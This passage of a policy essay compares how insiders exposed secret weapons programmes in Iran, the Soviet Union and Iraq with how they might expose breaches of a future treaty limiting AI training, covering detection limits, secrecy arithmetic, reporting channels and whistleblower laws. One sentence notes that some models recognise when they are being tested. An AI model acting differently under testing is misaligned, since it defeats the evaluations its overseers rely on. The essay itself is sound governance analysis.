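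There is no evidence that the exiles invented the claim about Kolahdouz, and they may have believed a bad informant. But the claim brought them headlines in July, and they lost little when the samples came back clean. The IAEA had to spend part of a nine-day mission checking it, in the month when the Board's deadline for Iran expired.

### How far a tip should move an inspector

A worked example helps show how much weight such reports deserve. Its numbers are illustrative and do not measure anybody's record.

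Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a certain building hides an enrichment plant. An exile group then names the building. The inspector judges that the group would be three times as likely to name it if the plant existed as if it did not, perhaps because the group would name 30% of real plants of this kind and 10% of innocent buildings that look like them. Using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the inspector multiplies the odds by three and gets 3 to 9, or a 25% chance.

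A satellite image then shows features that are ten times as likely at an enrichment plant as at an ordinary building. If the image is independent of the tip, the odds that the plant exists rise to 30 to 9, a probability of about 77%. Finally, a newspaper repeats the claim after hearing it from the same informant. It would probably have done so whether or not the informant was right, so the report is only very slightly more likely if the plant exists.

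| Evidence | How much likelier if the plant exists | Odds for the plant | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Exile tip | 3 times | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Independent image | 10 times | 30 to 9 | 77% |
| Second report from the same origin | 1.05 times | 31.5 to 9 | 78% |

An inspector who mistook the newspaper story for an independent tip would multiply by three again and reach 91%. The mistake is easy to make because groups that pass on information rarely say where they got it.

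The dispute over where the exiles got their information matters partly because it affects how much their announcement added as evidence. If they found Natanz themselves, the announcement gave the IAEA a second line of evidence alongside the American briefing. If somebody had leaked that briefing to them, the announcement should hardly have changed the Agency's estimate on 14 August. Even then, it could have been valuable as something the Agency could quote to Iran as a reason for asking questions.

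If inspectors visit a site and find nothing, the probability that it holds a real plant falls by an amount that depends on how often they would miss one. If they would miss one in three, finding nothing cancels the effect of the exile tip and returns the estimate from 25% to 10%. They might miss more often, given 89 days' warning and some doubt about which warehouse to enter. Finding nothing at Kolahdouz therefore made the site somewhat less suspicious than in July, but could not clear it completely.

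### Soviet defectors and an Iraqi one

Other cases suggest that private questioning can achieve more than a press conference, if it takes place. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built an enormous secret programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments suspected the programme existed, especially after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, but badly underestimated its scale.

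In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain, where specialists could question him at length. He described work on antibiotic-resistant plague. The British and American governments raised the matter privately with Moscow and obtained visits to four sites in January 1991, but Soviet officials denied everything. Ken Alibek, who had outranked Pasechnik as Biopreparat's second-in-command, left for the United States in 1992 and supported his account. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that year that the programme had existed.

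Two powerful governments were willing to use the information themselves, so pressing Mikhail Gorbachev did not require an exile group's press conference. They also chose how hard to press, and they had other business with him that they did not want to spoil. A public disclosure in 1989 would have left them less choice, but with no inspectorate to examine the sites, it might only have led to a stronger denial.

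"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed his reports to Washington but did not let American intelligence officers question him before the war, and they warned that they could not verify what he said. Powell nevertheless presented the claims to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. In 2011 the engineer admitted to The Guardian that he had made them up.

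Officials had had chances to discover that Curveball's account was false. The Silberman-Robb commission, which reviewed American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, reported in 2005 that satellite images had shown a wall where Curveball described vehicles passing through. Analysts assumed Iraq had put it up to deceive them. UN inspectors searched the site three days after Powell's speech and found no sign of the laboratories, but the invasion began the following month. Kerr had this history in mind when he wrote in 2005 that the IAEA was there to verify the exiles' claims about Iran, and that this "didn't much matter with Iraq".

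Curveball was a secret source who fabricated his claims, so secrecy does not protect against fabrication. His story also seemed to have support. Powell told the Security Council that he had four sources on the mobile laboratories, but the commission found that nearly all the American intelligence on the laboratories came from Curveball. One of the other three sources was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled a fabricator.

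## How much insiders could reveal about a breach of an AI agreement

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a country may train, so estimates of what insiders could add to enforcement have to rely on proposals and older cases. One of the strictest proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares its limits with those in other proposals. MIRI's draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, where an operation is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. It would monitor smaller runs down to 10²² operations, and clusters more powerful than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the field uses as a standard unit for comparing computing power.

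In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) explains that the draft he co-wrote also restricts research, because better algorithms and data could otherwise make up for missing chips. A state could therefore breach such an agreement by hiding a data centre, training above the limit in one that inspectors know about, or continuing banned research.

### Who would know, and what they could prove

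*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, lists the employees who would know of various violations. The table adapts that list to these three breaches and adds what each group could probably prove.

| Breach | Who would know | What they could show | What imagery and power data would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
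| Unregistered data centre | Builders, power engineers, chip buyers, guards and maintenance staff | The address, invoices, photographs and chip serial numbers | Small sites, and larger ones that the owner disguises |
| Training run above the limit | The engineers who ran it, the staff who allot chips to projects, and the officials who approved it | Logs, code and false declarations | What the chips are computing, unless inspectors have a suitable meter on site |
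| Banned research | The researchers and whoever directs them | Notes, code and results of experiments | Nearly everything, since the work may need only a few chips |

A builder could prove where a data centre is without knowing its purpose, as the exiles' informants may have done with Natanz. A researcher may know exactly what a project is for but have only files as evidence, and files are easy to forge.

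Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100s, which draw some 10 megawatts. In a test they cite, an image classifier found every facility in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better.

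A determined owner could hide a bigger data centre. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, an early survey, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that a state could build it underground, pump the heat into a lake or put it inside a power station. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the output range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. A state with such reactors might not need the public grid.

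The size of the cluster a cheat needs depends on where the agreement sets its limit. The next table assumes that an H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a training run achieves half of that, a share that Baker and colleagues describe as common.

| Limit on one training run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (MIRI's draft) | 23 days | 2 days | 6 hours |
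| 10²⁵ operations | 8 months | 23 days | 2 days |
| 10²⁷ operations (two other proposals) | 63 years | 6 years | 8 months |

To exceed a limit of 10²⁷ operations within a year, a state would need a cluster that it would struggle to hide from satellites. But it could exceed MIRI's limit in under a month with 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building. Insiders therefore matter most under strict limits, although breaches of those limits can also be the smallest and quickest, so the fewest people would know about them. A run just above MIRI's limit would also be a less serious breach, since Wasil and colleagues estimate that the most powerful systems of 2024 took about ten times as many operations. But as algorithms improve, each operation achieves more, so a run of that size could become dangerous later.

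In a known data centre, inspectors could learn more from the power supply than from an insider. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes how to catch an owner who trains a model while claiming only to run finished ones. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Inspectors check the readings in five-minute stretches, so a training run lasting weeks gives them thousands of chances to detect it. Most ways of disguising the training fail, and the rest slow it down or make the model learn less efficiently. An insider would still be useful if the owner tampered with the meter.

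Research is the hardest breach to detect from outside. Scher cites a study that found developers had used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models. He knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers on a secret project would eventually want more chips, and more people would then know about it.

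### What the proposals expect of insiders

Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include whistleblower protections. The main argument for relying on insiders is that a large project can stay secret only if many people keep quiet. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three prominent models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists leave out most of the people who build and run data centres.

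Insiders would also be available sooner than most verification technology, because a whistleblower programme needs no new hardware. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They expected satellites and spying to help little with this, because a state cannot reliably learn the details of another's computing without its cooperation.

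The proposals differ on how much cooperation insiders would need from the suspected state. Wasil and colleagues class whistleblowing, like satellites, as a method a state can use without the suspect's permission. But they warn that a determined government could stop employees from contacting inspectors, and they suggest regular interviews as a remedy. Those interviews would need the suspected government's permission, so whistleblowing depends more on its cooperation than their classification implies.

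Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, examine this problem in the most depth. Encrypted messaging protects messages in transit, but does little for an employee whom the state is filming or whose computer it has hacked. They propose that the agreement require each state to send relevant employees regularly to a building that inspectors have secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that an employee with something to report would not stand out.

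Employees visiting the inspectors could read the state's declarations about their own work and say whether they were true. Even people who had never noticed a violation could recognise a false statement. A state might send impostors or leave out staff who might contradict it. To detect this, inspectors could look for gaps in publication records and test whether visitors knew what their jobs required. Any of the visitors could also reveal the deception.

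This arrangement suits a declared company, where inspectors can list the staff. It would help much less with a secret laboratory, because the government would not send anyone who worked there. Those workers might still appear on an older list of known researchers, and their absence would give inspectors a reason to ask where they had gone.

Scher describes 28 ways to verify a ban on AI research, eight of them aimed at secret projects. He ranks whistleblowers first among those eight, and expects them and intelligence gathering to be the most effective. The ranking is his informal judgement, and whistleblowers rank high partly because the alternatives are poor. He thinks AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes because it needs relatively few chips, and only its chips and data centres leave much physical trace.

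Baker and colleagues go further and claim that a full whistleblower programme could verify compliance by itself. But they also call the effectiveness of such programmes "unclear", because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A simple calculation shows that the second judgement is easier to defend.

### The arithmetic of keeping a secret

Suppose that n people know of a breach and that each has the same small probability p of reporting it in any year, regardless of what the others do. The probability that at least one of them reports it within t years is

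P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

The exponent is the number of person-years of secrecy. If p is 0.1%, a project with 1,000 insiders has a 63% chance of exposure in its first year. A project with 50 insiders has a 5% chance in one year and a 22% chance in five. The chance of exposure reaches 50% after about eight months for the larger project and almost 14 years for the smaller one.

| People who know | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
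|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 287 (contributors to GPT-4) | 3% | 25% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,254 (contributors to Gemini) | 12% | 71% | Over 99.9% |

The table gives the chance of at least one report within a year. Nobody has measured p for AI workers, and for a group the size of GPT-4's, values of p that all sound plausible give chances from 3% to 94%. The formula is therefore a poor forecast, but it is more useful for comparing projects, because it shows that halving the number of insiders helps a cheat about as much as halving each insider's chance of reporting.

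Insiders may have little time to report a breach. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares AI agreements with nuclear arms control and points out that detecting a banned run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". We should therefore count t only until the first copy leaves the building. If 287 people worked for six months before that happened, the chance of a report in time would be 13% at p = 0.1%.

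Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the size of facility that detection methods can find, but not how long the search would take. An estimate of the search time would be more useful to a government deciding whether to sign, because a method that finds every hidden site after three years may be too slow.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that insiders are interchangeable and act independently, but neither would be true. A government would vet its recruits, watch them and threaten them with prison. If these measures cut each insider's chance of reporting (p) tenfold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people reported within a year would fall from 63% to 10%.

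For small teams, vetting also makes waiting less useful than the simple formula implies. Suppose only one person in 100 would ever report a breach, and that such a person has a 10% chance of doing so each year. The average chance per person is still 0.1% a year. But a group of 50 has a 60% chance of containing no such person, in which case nobody will ever report the breach. After 20 years, the chance of a report would be 36%, compared with 63% under the simple formula.

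Shared loyalty has a similar effect on large groups. If a project's staff all believe that a rival country is cheating too, they may all stay silent. If there is an even chance that p is zero for this reason, and p is otherwise 0.2%, the average p is 0.1%. With 1,000 insiders, the formula would use that average to give a 63% chance of a report in the first year, but the actual chance is 43%. Over five years the actual chance levels off at 50%, while the formula gives 99%. Shared feeling can also make reports more likely, since an accident or an alarming order could prompt many people to come forward at once.

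Compartments reduce the number of people who understand what they are seeing. A state could employ 1,000 people on a project and tell only 50 of them what it was for, but the other 950 could still help inspectors. An electrician who knows that a "warehouse" draws ten megawatts can contradict a declaration without having heard of a training run. This is why it matters that inspectors show employees the declarations and don't just wait for somebody to report a crime.

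Automation may be the most serious problem. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A covert project would then need chips but hardly any human researchers. If each person has a 0.1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, cutting GPT-4's 287 contributors to 30 would lower the chance of at least one report that year from 25% to 3%. Baker and colleagues reply that senior officials and the people who build and maintain data centres would remain. Adding 300 builders, technicians and guards, each as likely to report as the researchers, would raise the chance to 28%.

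Automation would shift the search for insiders from laboratories towards building sites and suppliers. Workers there would be less likely to recognise a breach, and a state that hid a few hundred chips in an existing building would need very few of them. Baker and colleagues also suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to report violations. A state could remove that training, but whoever did so would become another human witness.

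The formula also counts any report as a success. A real report has to reach inspectors and persuade them, and like the exiles' tips, it would only raise their estimate of the probability of a breach. If one report in five led to an inspection in time, the chance of success in the first year with 1,000 insiders would be 18%.

### How often people have spoken

Two older secrets suggest that a yearly probability of 0.1% per insider may be much too high for a closed state. Biopreparat, the Soviet germ weapons organisation, dated from the mid-1970s, and about 15 years passed before Pasechnik became its first senior insider to reach the West. If 5,000 of its staff understood the real purpose of their work, there was one report in 75,000 person-years, or a yearly probability of about 0.0013% per person. If only 1,000 understood, the probability was about 0.007%. At these rates, an AI project with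 1,000 insiders would have a 1% to 7% chance of being exposed each year.

One defection is too little evidence to estimate a rate precisely, and the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. Unlike Soviet scientists, who could rarely travel, most AI researchers can, but a government planning a serious breach could confiscate their passports.

Iran's centrifuge programme began in 1985, and about 17 years passed before anyone publicly named the company behind its secret workshop. If 100 people knew of the work throughout, and each had a 0.1% chance per year of reporting it, there was an 82% chance that at least one would have done so by then. Somebody may have reported it privately. Natanz became public within about two years of the start of construction. A building site employs more people than a workshop, and neighbours can see it. By the same reasoning, a large new data centre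 would probably be discovered long before a small research group in a rented office.

Studies of whistleblowers can explain why people speak, but not how many stay silent. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) randomly samples whistleblowers from public lists of notable cases. At least 87% of them apparently acted for moral reasons, only 13% reported anonymously, and 13% received death threats. Everyone in the sample had spoken, so it can't be used to estimate p. Lists of notable cases probably also leave out many anonymous reporters, because nobody knows who they were.

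If moral motives really are this common, the way a government presents a secret project to its staff matters a great deal. Staff have more reason to talk if they think they are breaking a treaty that protects everyone than if they think they are defending their country against a cheating rival. A public agreement would help. Under MIRI's draft, the banned research would be a crime, and Scher guesses that worldwide effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He also wants leaders to declare publicly that following orders is no excuse, which would make it harder for those running a secret project to claim that its work was legitimate.

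AI workers have shown some willingness to criticise their employers. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of leading AI companies published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. A current employee of Google DeepMind signed by name, but all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, even though the letter revealed no secret and broke no law.

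Open letters and public resignations by AI workers are weak evidence of what the same people would do inside a state project. Someone who signs a letter shares the risk with others and might lose a job or some equity, while someone who exposes a state secret usually acts alone and may go to prison or worse. Those who resign in protest also lose their access to inside information. Such acts show that some AI workers put public safety above loyalty to an employer, but a state recruiting for a secret project would presumably avoid anyone who had signed such a letter.

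### How far Natanz resembles a data centre

The comparison with Natanz works best for buildings and chips. A large data centre, like a centrifuge hall, needs land, electricity and specialised equipment from a few suppliers. An informant can give inspectors its address, and they can visit it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public information already links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unexplained. That is a good start for a chip registry, but the unexplained chips would still be enough for many secret clusters.

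The chips in a data centre, like the machines in a half-built centrifuge plant, do not show what their owner intends. But uranium particles survived Iran's renovation of the Kalaye Electric workshop, whereas a data centre operator could delete the code and logs of a banned training run in an afternoon, replace the disks and resume permitted work. Somebody could carry the finished model away on a few drives.

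A delay in inspection would do more harm under an AI agreement than it did at Natanz. Inspectors reached Natanz 191 days after the exiles' press conference, and Iran had still not put uranium into the plant. In the same period, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete eight training runs, each at MIRI's proposed limit on training compute.

A state might also train large models across many small data centres instead of in a single hall, which would leave much less for satellites to find. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency. But more sites need more builders, guards and technicians, so Baker and colleagues expect insiders to remain useful against this tactic when other methods fail.

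### Records that could take the place of samples

Inspectors took the swabs themselves, and Iran could not easily control the results. A leaked file lacks both advantages. An insider's copy of a training log might be genuine, altered or invented, and to test it, inspectors would need an independent record made before the dispute began.

Several of the proposed records would allow checks similar to those that worked in Iran. Inspectors there weighed UF6 cylinders. In a data centre, they could use power measurements to estimate how much computing had been done and check whether the declared jobs accounted for all of it. Baker and colleagues warn that such estimates have wide margins of error, so a small secret job could be hidden among large permitted ones, much as Iran hid uranium among its processing losses.

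MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 overview of verification methods, suggests that data centres log what their chips do and that inspectors rerun a fraction of the logged jobs on hardware both sides trust. If a rerun did not reproduce the declared result, that would be evidence of a false declaration. This is probably the nearest counterpart to sending swabs to a laboratory, since inspectors would choose the sample and repeat the measurement. The method covers only jobs that the owner has logged.

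Scher proposes reviewing the code of training runs on monitored chips for undeclared methods. A secret group might develop a new algorithm on a few hidden chips and then want to use it on a large, registered cluster. Finding the algorithm in that cluster's code would be like finding depleted UF4 in a country that said it had never made any. A state that kept both the research and the training on hidden chips would escape this check.

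He also suggests testing finished models for improvements that the permitted chips and research cannot explain. This resembles the centrifuge experts' inference about Iran's tests, but those experts could draw on decades of experience with centrifuges. AI researchers still can't predict well what a given amount of training will produce, and some models can now recognise when they are being tested. An unexplained improvement would therefore justify further questions but prove little by itself. Inspectors could not find one if the state kept the model to itself.

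The most useful evidence an insider could bring of a hidden site may be the serial number of a chip there. If inspectors had tracked chips from the factory, they could look up the number in their register, which the informant could not have altered, and see where the chip was supposed to be. The number alone would not show that the chip had moved, because somebody could have copied it from a shipping list, but inspectors would know which declared data centre to visit and what to count there.

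Complete files would be more persuasive, but they would create a problem that uranium particles did not. An insider who smuggled out a banned model to prove it existed would be spreading what the agreement was meant to contain. Baker and colleagues would not protect such transfers as whistleblowing. Daley adds that each extra piece of evidence about a data centre may also reveal military or commercial secrets, which makes states less willing to grant access.

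Digital fingerprints could ease both difficulties. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of an organisation's code, which inspectors could audit later. If inspectors held the fingerprints from the start, an employee could point to a particular entry, and the organisation would have to produce the matching file. If the organisation had deleted the file, it would be unable to explain the entry. However, the ledger would have to be outside the state's control, and it would not cover undeclared laboratories.

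## How a reporting channel for AI insiders and exile groups would have to work

An insider who has a serial number or a ledger entry to report needs a safe place to send it, and inspectors need to act on the report before the evidence disappears. No international body receives such reports about AI. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would create one, and its tenth article covers both informants and short-notice inspections. The draft would prevent several of the problems inspectors had in Iran but would work badly if the accused state were the United States or China.

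### Receiving the report

The IAEA could not question the people who had told the exiles about Natanz, because Jafarzadeh named none of them. A reporting office therefore needs a way to question sources without learning their names. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* does this for the EU's AI law, letting informants send documents, follow the progress of a report and answer questions anonymously. An employee whose computer nobody is watching could use something similar. Where the state watches its researchers, it would be safer for them to visit a building secured by inspectors, as Baker and colleagues propose.

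The office should record when each report arrives and what it contains. The claim that the IAEA knew of Natanz before the exiles disclosed it depends on officials' estimate of "about six months". A dated log would have confirmed or corrected that estimate.

The channel must also keep each report from the government accused in it. MIRI's draft treaty includes a promise to protect informants' identities, but the same article requires the treaty's technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives. If an engineer in Shanghai reported a hidden data centre, the Chinese government would receive the report. Removing the engineer's name might not help, because only a dozen people may know what the data centre looks like inside. The treaty would need an exception to this sharing requirement for reports about either government.

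### Tracing its origin

Before checking a claim, analysts should ask whether the informant saw what the claim describes or heard about it from someone else, when this happened, and who else knows. If an exile group's spokesman refuses to answer, as Jafarzadeh did in July 2003, analysts should treat the claim's origin as unknown.

Analysts could give every report an origin number, shared by all reports that go back to the same person or document. If two reports might share an origin, they should count as one until evidence shows they are separate. Under this rule, the American briefing of June 2002 and the exiles' announcement that August would have counted as a single report. If the exiles had found Natanz themselves, the rule would have treated good independent evidence as a repeat. But it would have guarded against the mistake behind Powell's claim to have four sources on Iraq's mobile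 laboratories.

### Weighing one report against everything known about a country

The IAEA already has a routine for combining information of uneven quality, which it calls state evaluation. About once a year, the Agency's analysts review what they know about each country, sort it into three streams, and check each stream against the others. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 tools that the Agency uses in state evaluation and looks for an AI counterpart to each. The examples in the table come from the Iranian case and from proposals for AI.

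| Stream | In Iran | Under an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What the state reports | Design information for the Esfahan plant; the declared weight of each UF6 cylinder | Lists of chips and data centres; declared training runs |
| What inspectors collect | Cylinder weights; swabs from walls and equipment | Power readings; chip counts; reruns of declared jobs |
| Other information | Exile statements; satellite images; the supplier state's confirmation | Insider reports; customs records; satellite images |

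In this method, a report gains credibility if it explains a mismatch that analysts have already noticed. A claim about a secret enrichment site, for example, would have explained why Iran was building a plant to make UF6. Similarly, if customs records showed that a country had imported 2,000 more chips than inspectors could find in its data centres, a technician's report of 2,000 chips in a warehouse would explain the difference.

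If the records show no surplus, analysts should trust the report less but not reject it. A MIRI researcher guesses that even under a working agreement, between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape tracking worldwide, enough for 10 to 500 hidden clusters of 1,000 chips each.

A picture of the whole country can also mislead analysts, because almost any report seems to fit a country they already distrust. Analysts made this kind of mistake when they assumed that Iraq had built a wall to deceive satellites. Before looking at any images, analysts could guard against this by writing down what they would expect to see if the report were false.

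Krawec thinks the IAEA's Open Source Information System is the tool most worth copying soon. This database automatically collects news, company announcements, social media posts and scientific articles, adding new material twice a day. Software tags each item with its country, facility, publisher and likely relevance, and an analyst then confirms or discards it. A research group could build a public version for AI without any government's consent, although its coverage would be incomplete.

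Publisher tags are not enough for judging tips, because if ten newspapers quoted one press conference, the database would show ten items from ten publishers. Somebody would have to add the original source by hand. A public database would also help forgers, who could write a report that agreed with everything in it. Inspectors should therefore check each report against at least one record that outsiders cannot see. A confidential list of the hardware in each data centre would be ideal, but Krawec rates this as much less feasible because a central authority would need the power to demand it.

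### Asking for an explanation and getting in

At both Natanz and Kalaye Electric, the IAEA asked first and then waited months, which gave Iran time to renovate Kalaye. Asking first is reasonable when the evidence is hard to move, like a large building's power supply. When the evidence is files, the agency should ask for an explanation and demand entry at the same time.

MIRI's draft gives a state 24 hours to admit inspectors once the treaty's Executive Council has called for a "challenge inspection". In the meantime, officials from another member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would complete only about 4% of a training run at the draft's limit in that time, but staff could erase every log, and searching vehicles would not stop them from sending the model out over a cable. The treaty should therefore require the operator to disconnect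 the site and preserve its disks as soon as the notice arrives, and treat any later deletion as a breach.

The draft copies this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) notes that an inspection under the convention can start within 12 hours of notification. Those 12 hours are the notice given before the team reaches the country, and the host can then take up to another 108 hours to admit it to the site. No state asked for such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared demands in return, or the embarrassment of an inspection that found nothing, which also worried officials in Vienna before the Natanz visit.

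The larger problem is that the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council, whose first members are these two countries, must approve each inspection by consensus, and the article makes no exception for a member under suspicion. Iran, by contrast, had a seat on the IAEA's Board in September 2003 but no veto.

The treaty should take away the accused state's vote and, because that state could still refuse entry, penalise refusal. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make non-cooperation a breach in itself and let other members presume that the state has something to hide. Those members would still have to act on that presumption. Wasil points out that the nuclear and chemical inspectorates rely on the Security Council and individual governments for enforcement, and that stricter measures against Syria were blocked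 in the Council, where its ally Russia has a veto.

### Publishing or withholding the result

If a claim was made publicly, the agency should publish what inspectors found, even if they found nothing. Otherwise a group loses very little when its claim fails, as happened with Kolahdouz. If the report was private, publishing the details could expose the informant, especially if inspectors walked straight to one room. The agency could hide its interest by searching other rooms too, and publish only the outcome. It should also keep quiet while it follows leads to other sites, so that nobody has time to empty them.

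Informants also need to hear what happened to their reports, or they may conclude that they were ignored and go to the press. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the EU's AI Office promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. That wait is reasonable for a breach of company rules but too long for a hidden cluster, which could finish several banned training runs in that time.

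### What the law offers AI insiders

The EU's law goes furthest of the four laws and proposals below. Anyone "professionally connected" to a developer of general-purpose AI models may use the Commission's whistleblower tool. At first, users had little legal protection. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that the law did not protect them from retaliation for breaking a non-disclosure agreement.

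The EU Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the same date for the start of enforcement. The directive bans retaliation and covers contractors and suppliers' staff. It also protects people who break a secrecy agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary to reveal the breach. But it leaves national rules on classified information in place, and the AI Act excludes systems built solely for military, defence or national security purposes. A researcher on a secret state project might therefore have no breach to report.

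California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from using contracts or policies to stop certain staff from reporting dangers. These staff may report them to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with the problem (statute text from Counsel Stack, a legal database).

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects any employee who reports a violation of it, but it protects reports of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law only when they come from employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. The institute finds it unclear which jobs qualify, and the protections apply only to employment contracts under California law. An engineer who ran a secret training job might not qualify, and an independent contractor would not. Employees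 who do not qualify keep their rights under the state's general whistleblower law, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*.

Commentators disagree about what a mistreated employee could win under SB 53. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) predicts that employees could sue for any harm suffered. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages. A court will probably have to settle this.

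The final version of New York's RAISE Act omits the whistleblower protections that earlier drafts contained, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's general labour law still applies to employees who report dangers to the public. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with amendments that the governor signed in March 2026.

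The broadest American protection, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is only a bill. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security flaws, violations of federal law involving AI, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger. They could not sign these rights away, and those who won a case would get their jobs back and double their lost pay. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a bill tracker updated in June 2026, lists no action since the bill went to committee on the day it was introduced. The bill covers only "lawful" acts, so it would not protect someone who disclosed classified information illegally.

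| Law | Status in late 2026 | Whom it protects | Secrecy agreements | Classified work | Who may receive a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive, with the AI Office's tool | Has covered AI Act reports since 2 August 2026 | Employees, contractors and suppliers' staff | Reporters may break them if necessary | National secrecy rules still apply | The employer, national authorities and the AI Office |
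| California's SB 53 | In force | Employees, with more protection for some safety staff | Cannot stop those safety staff from reporting | Cannot override federal secrecy law | The attorney general, federal authorities and some managers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Nobody, as it has no whistleblower provisions | – | – | – |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill in committee | Current and former employees and contractors | Cannot remove the bill's protections | Protects only lawful disclosures | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and the employer |

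These laws protect people who report a company to their own government, and none is designed for someone who reports that government to an international inspectorate. An American who learned of a secret government training run could go to Congress under Grassley's bill, which might be enough if Congress did not already know. Someone in a country without an independent legislature would have no equivalent. The laws also deal mainly with retaliation by employers, whereas a government can imprison the informant.

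### Protecting someone who reports a government

According to the notes in MIRI's draft treaty, neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor IAEA safeguards would protect an informant from his or her own government. The draft would forbid member states to dismiss, prosecute, imprison or restrict the movement of anyone who reported a breach in good faith. These protections would cover officials, contractors, suppliers and family members, and mistreating them would violate the proposed treaty.

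Such a promise would be hard to enforce. A government could charge an informant with tax evasion and deny any link to the report, and other states could not object without revealing that the person had talked. The promise would still be useful if each state had to write it into domestic law. The US Espionage Act, for example, punishes people who give defence secrets to anyone "not entitled to receive" them, and it has no public-interest exception. An amendment could entitle the treaty's inspectors to receive evidence of a breach. Governments would object that spies could then pose as whistleblowers, so the amendment should cover only agreed kinds of evidence that informants give to inspectors.

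For informants whose government ignores the treaty, asylum would be more dependable. MIRI's draft would have member states offer it to informants and their families, along with travel documents and safe transit. There are small precedents in American law. A 1949 law allowed up to a hundred defectors a year to settle with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists. But ordinary refugee law protects people only once they are outside their own country, so it would not help researchers whose passports the state had confiscated.

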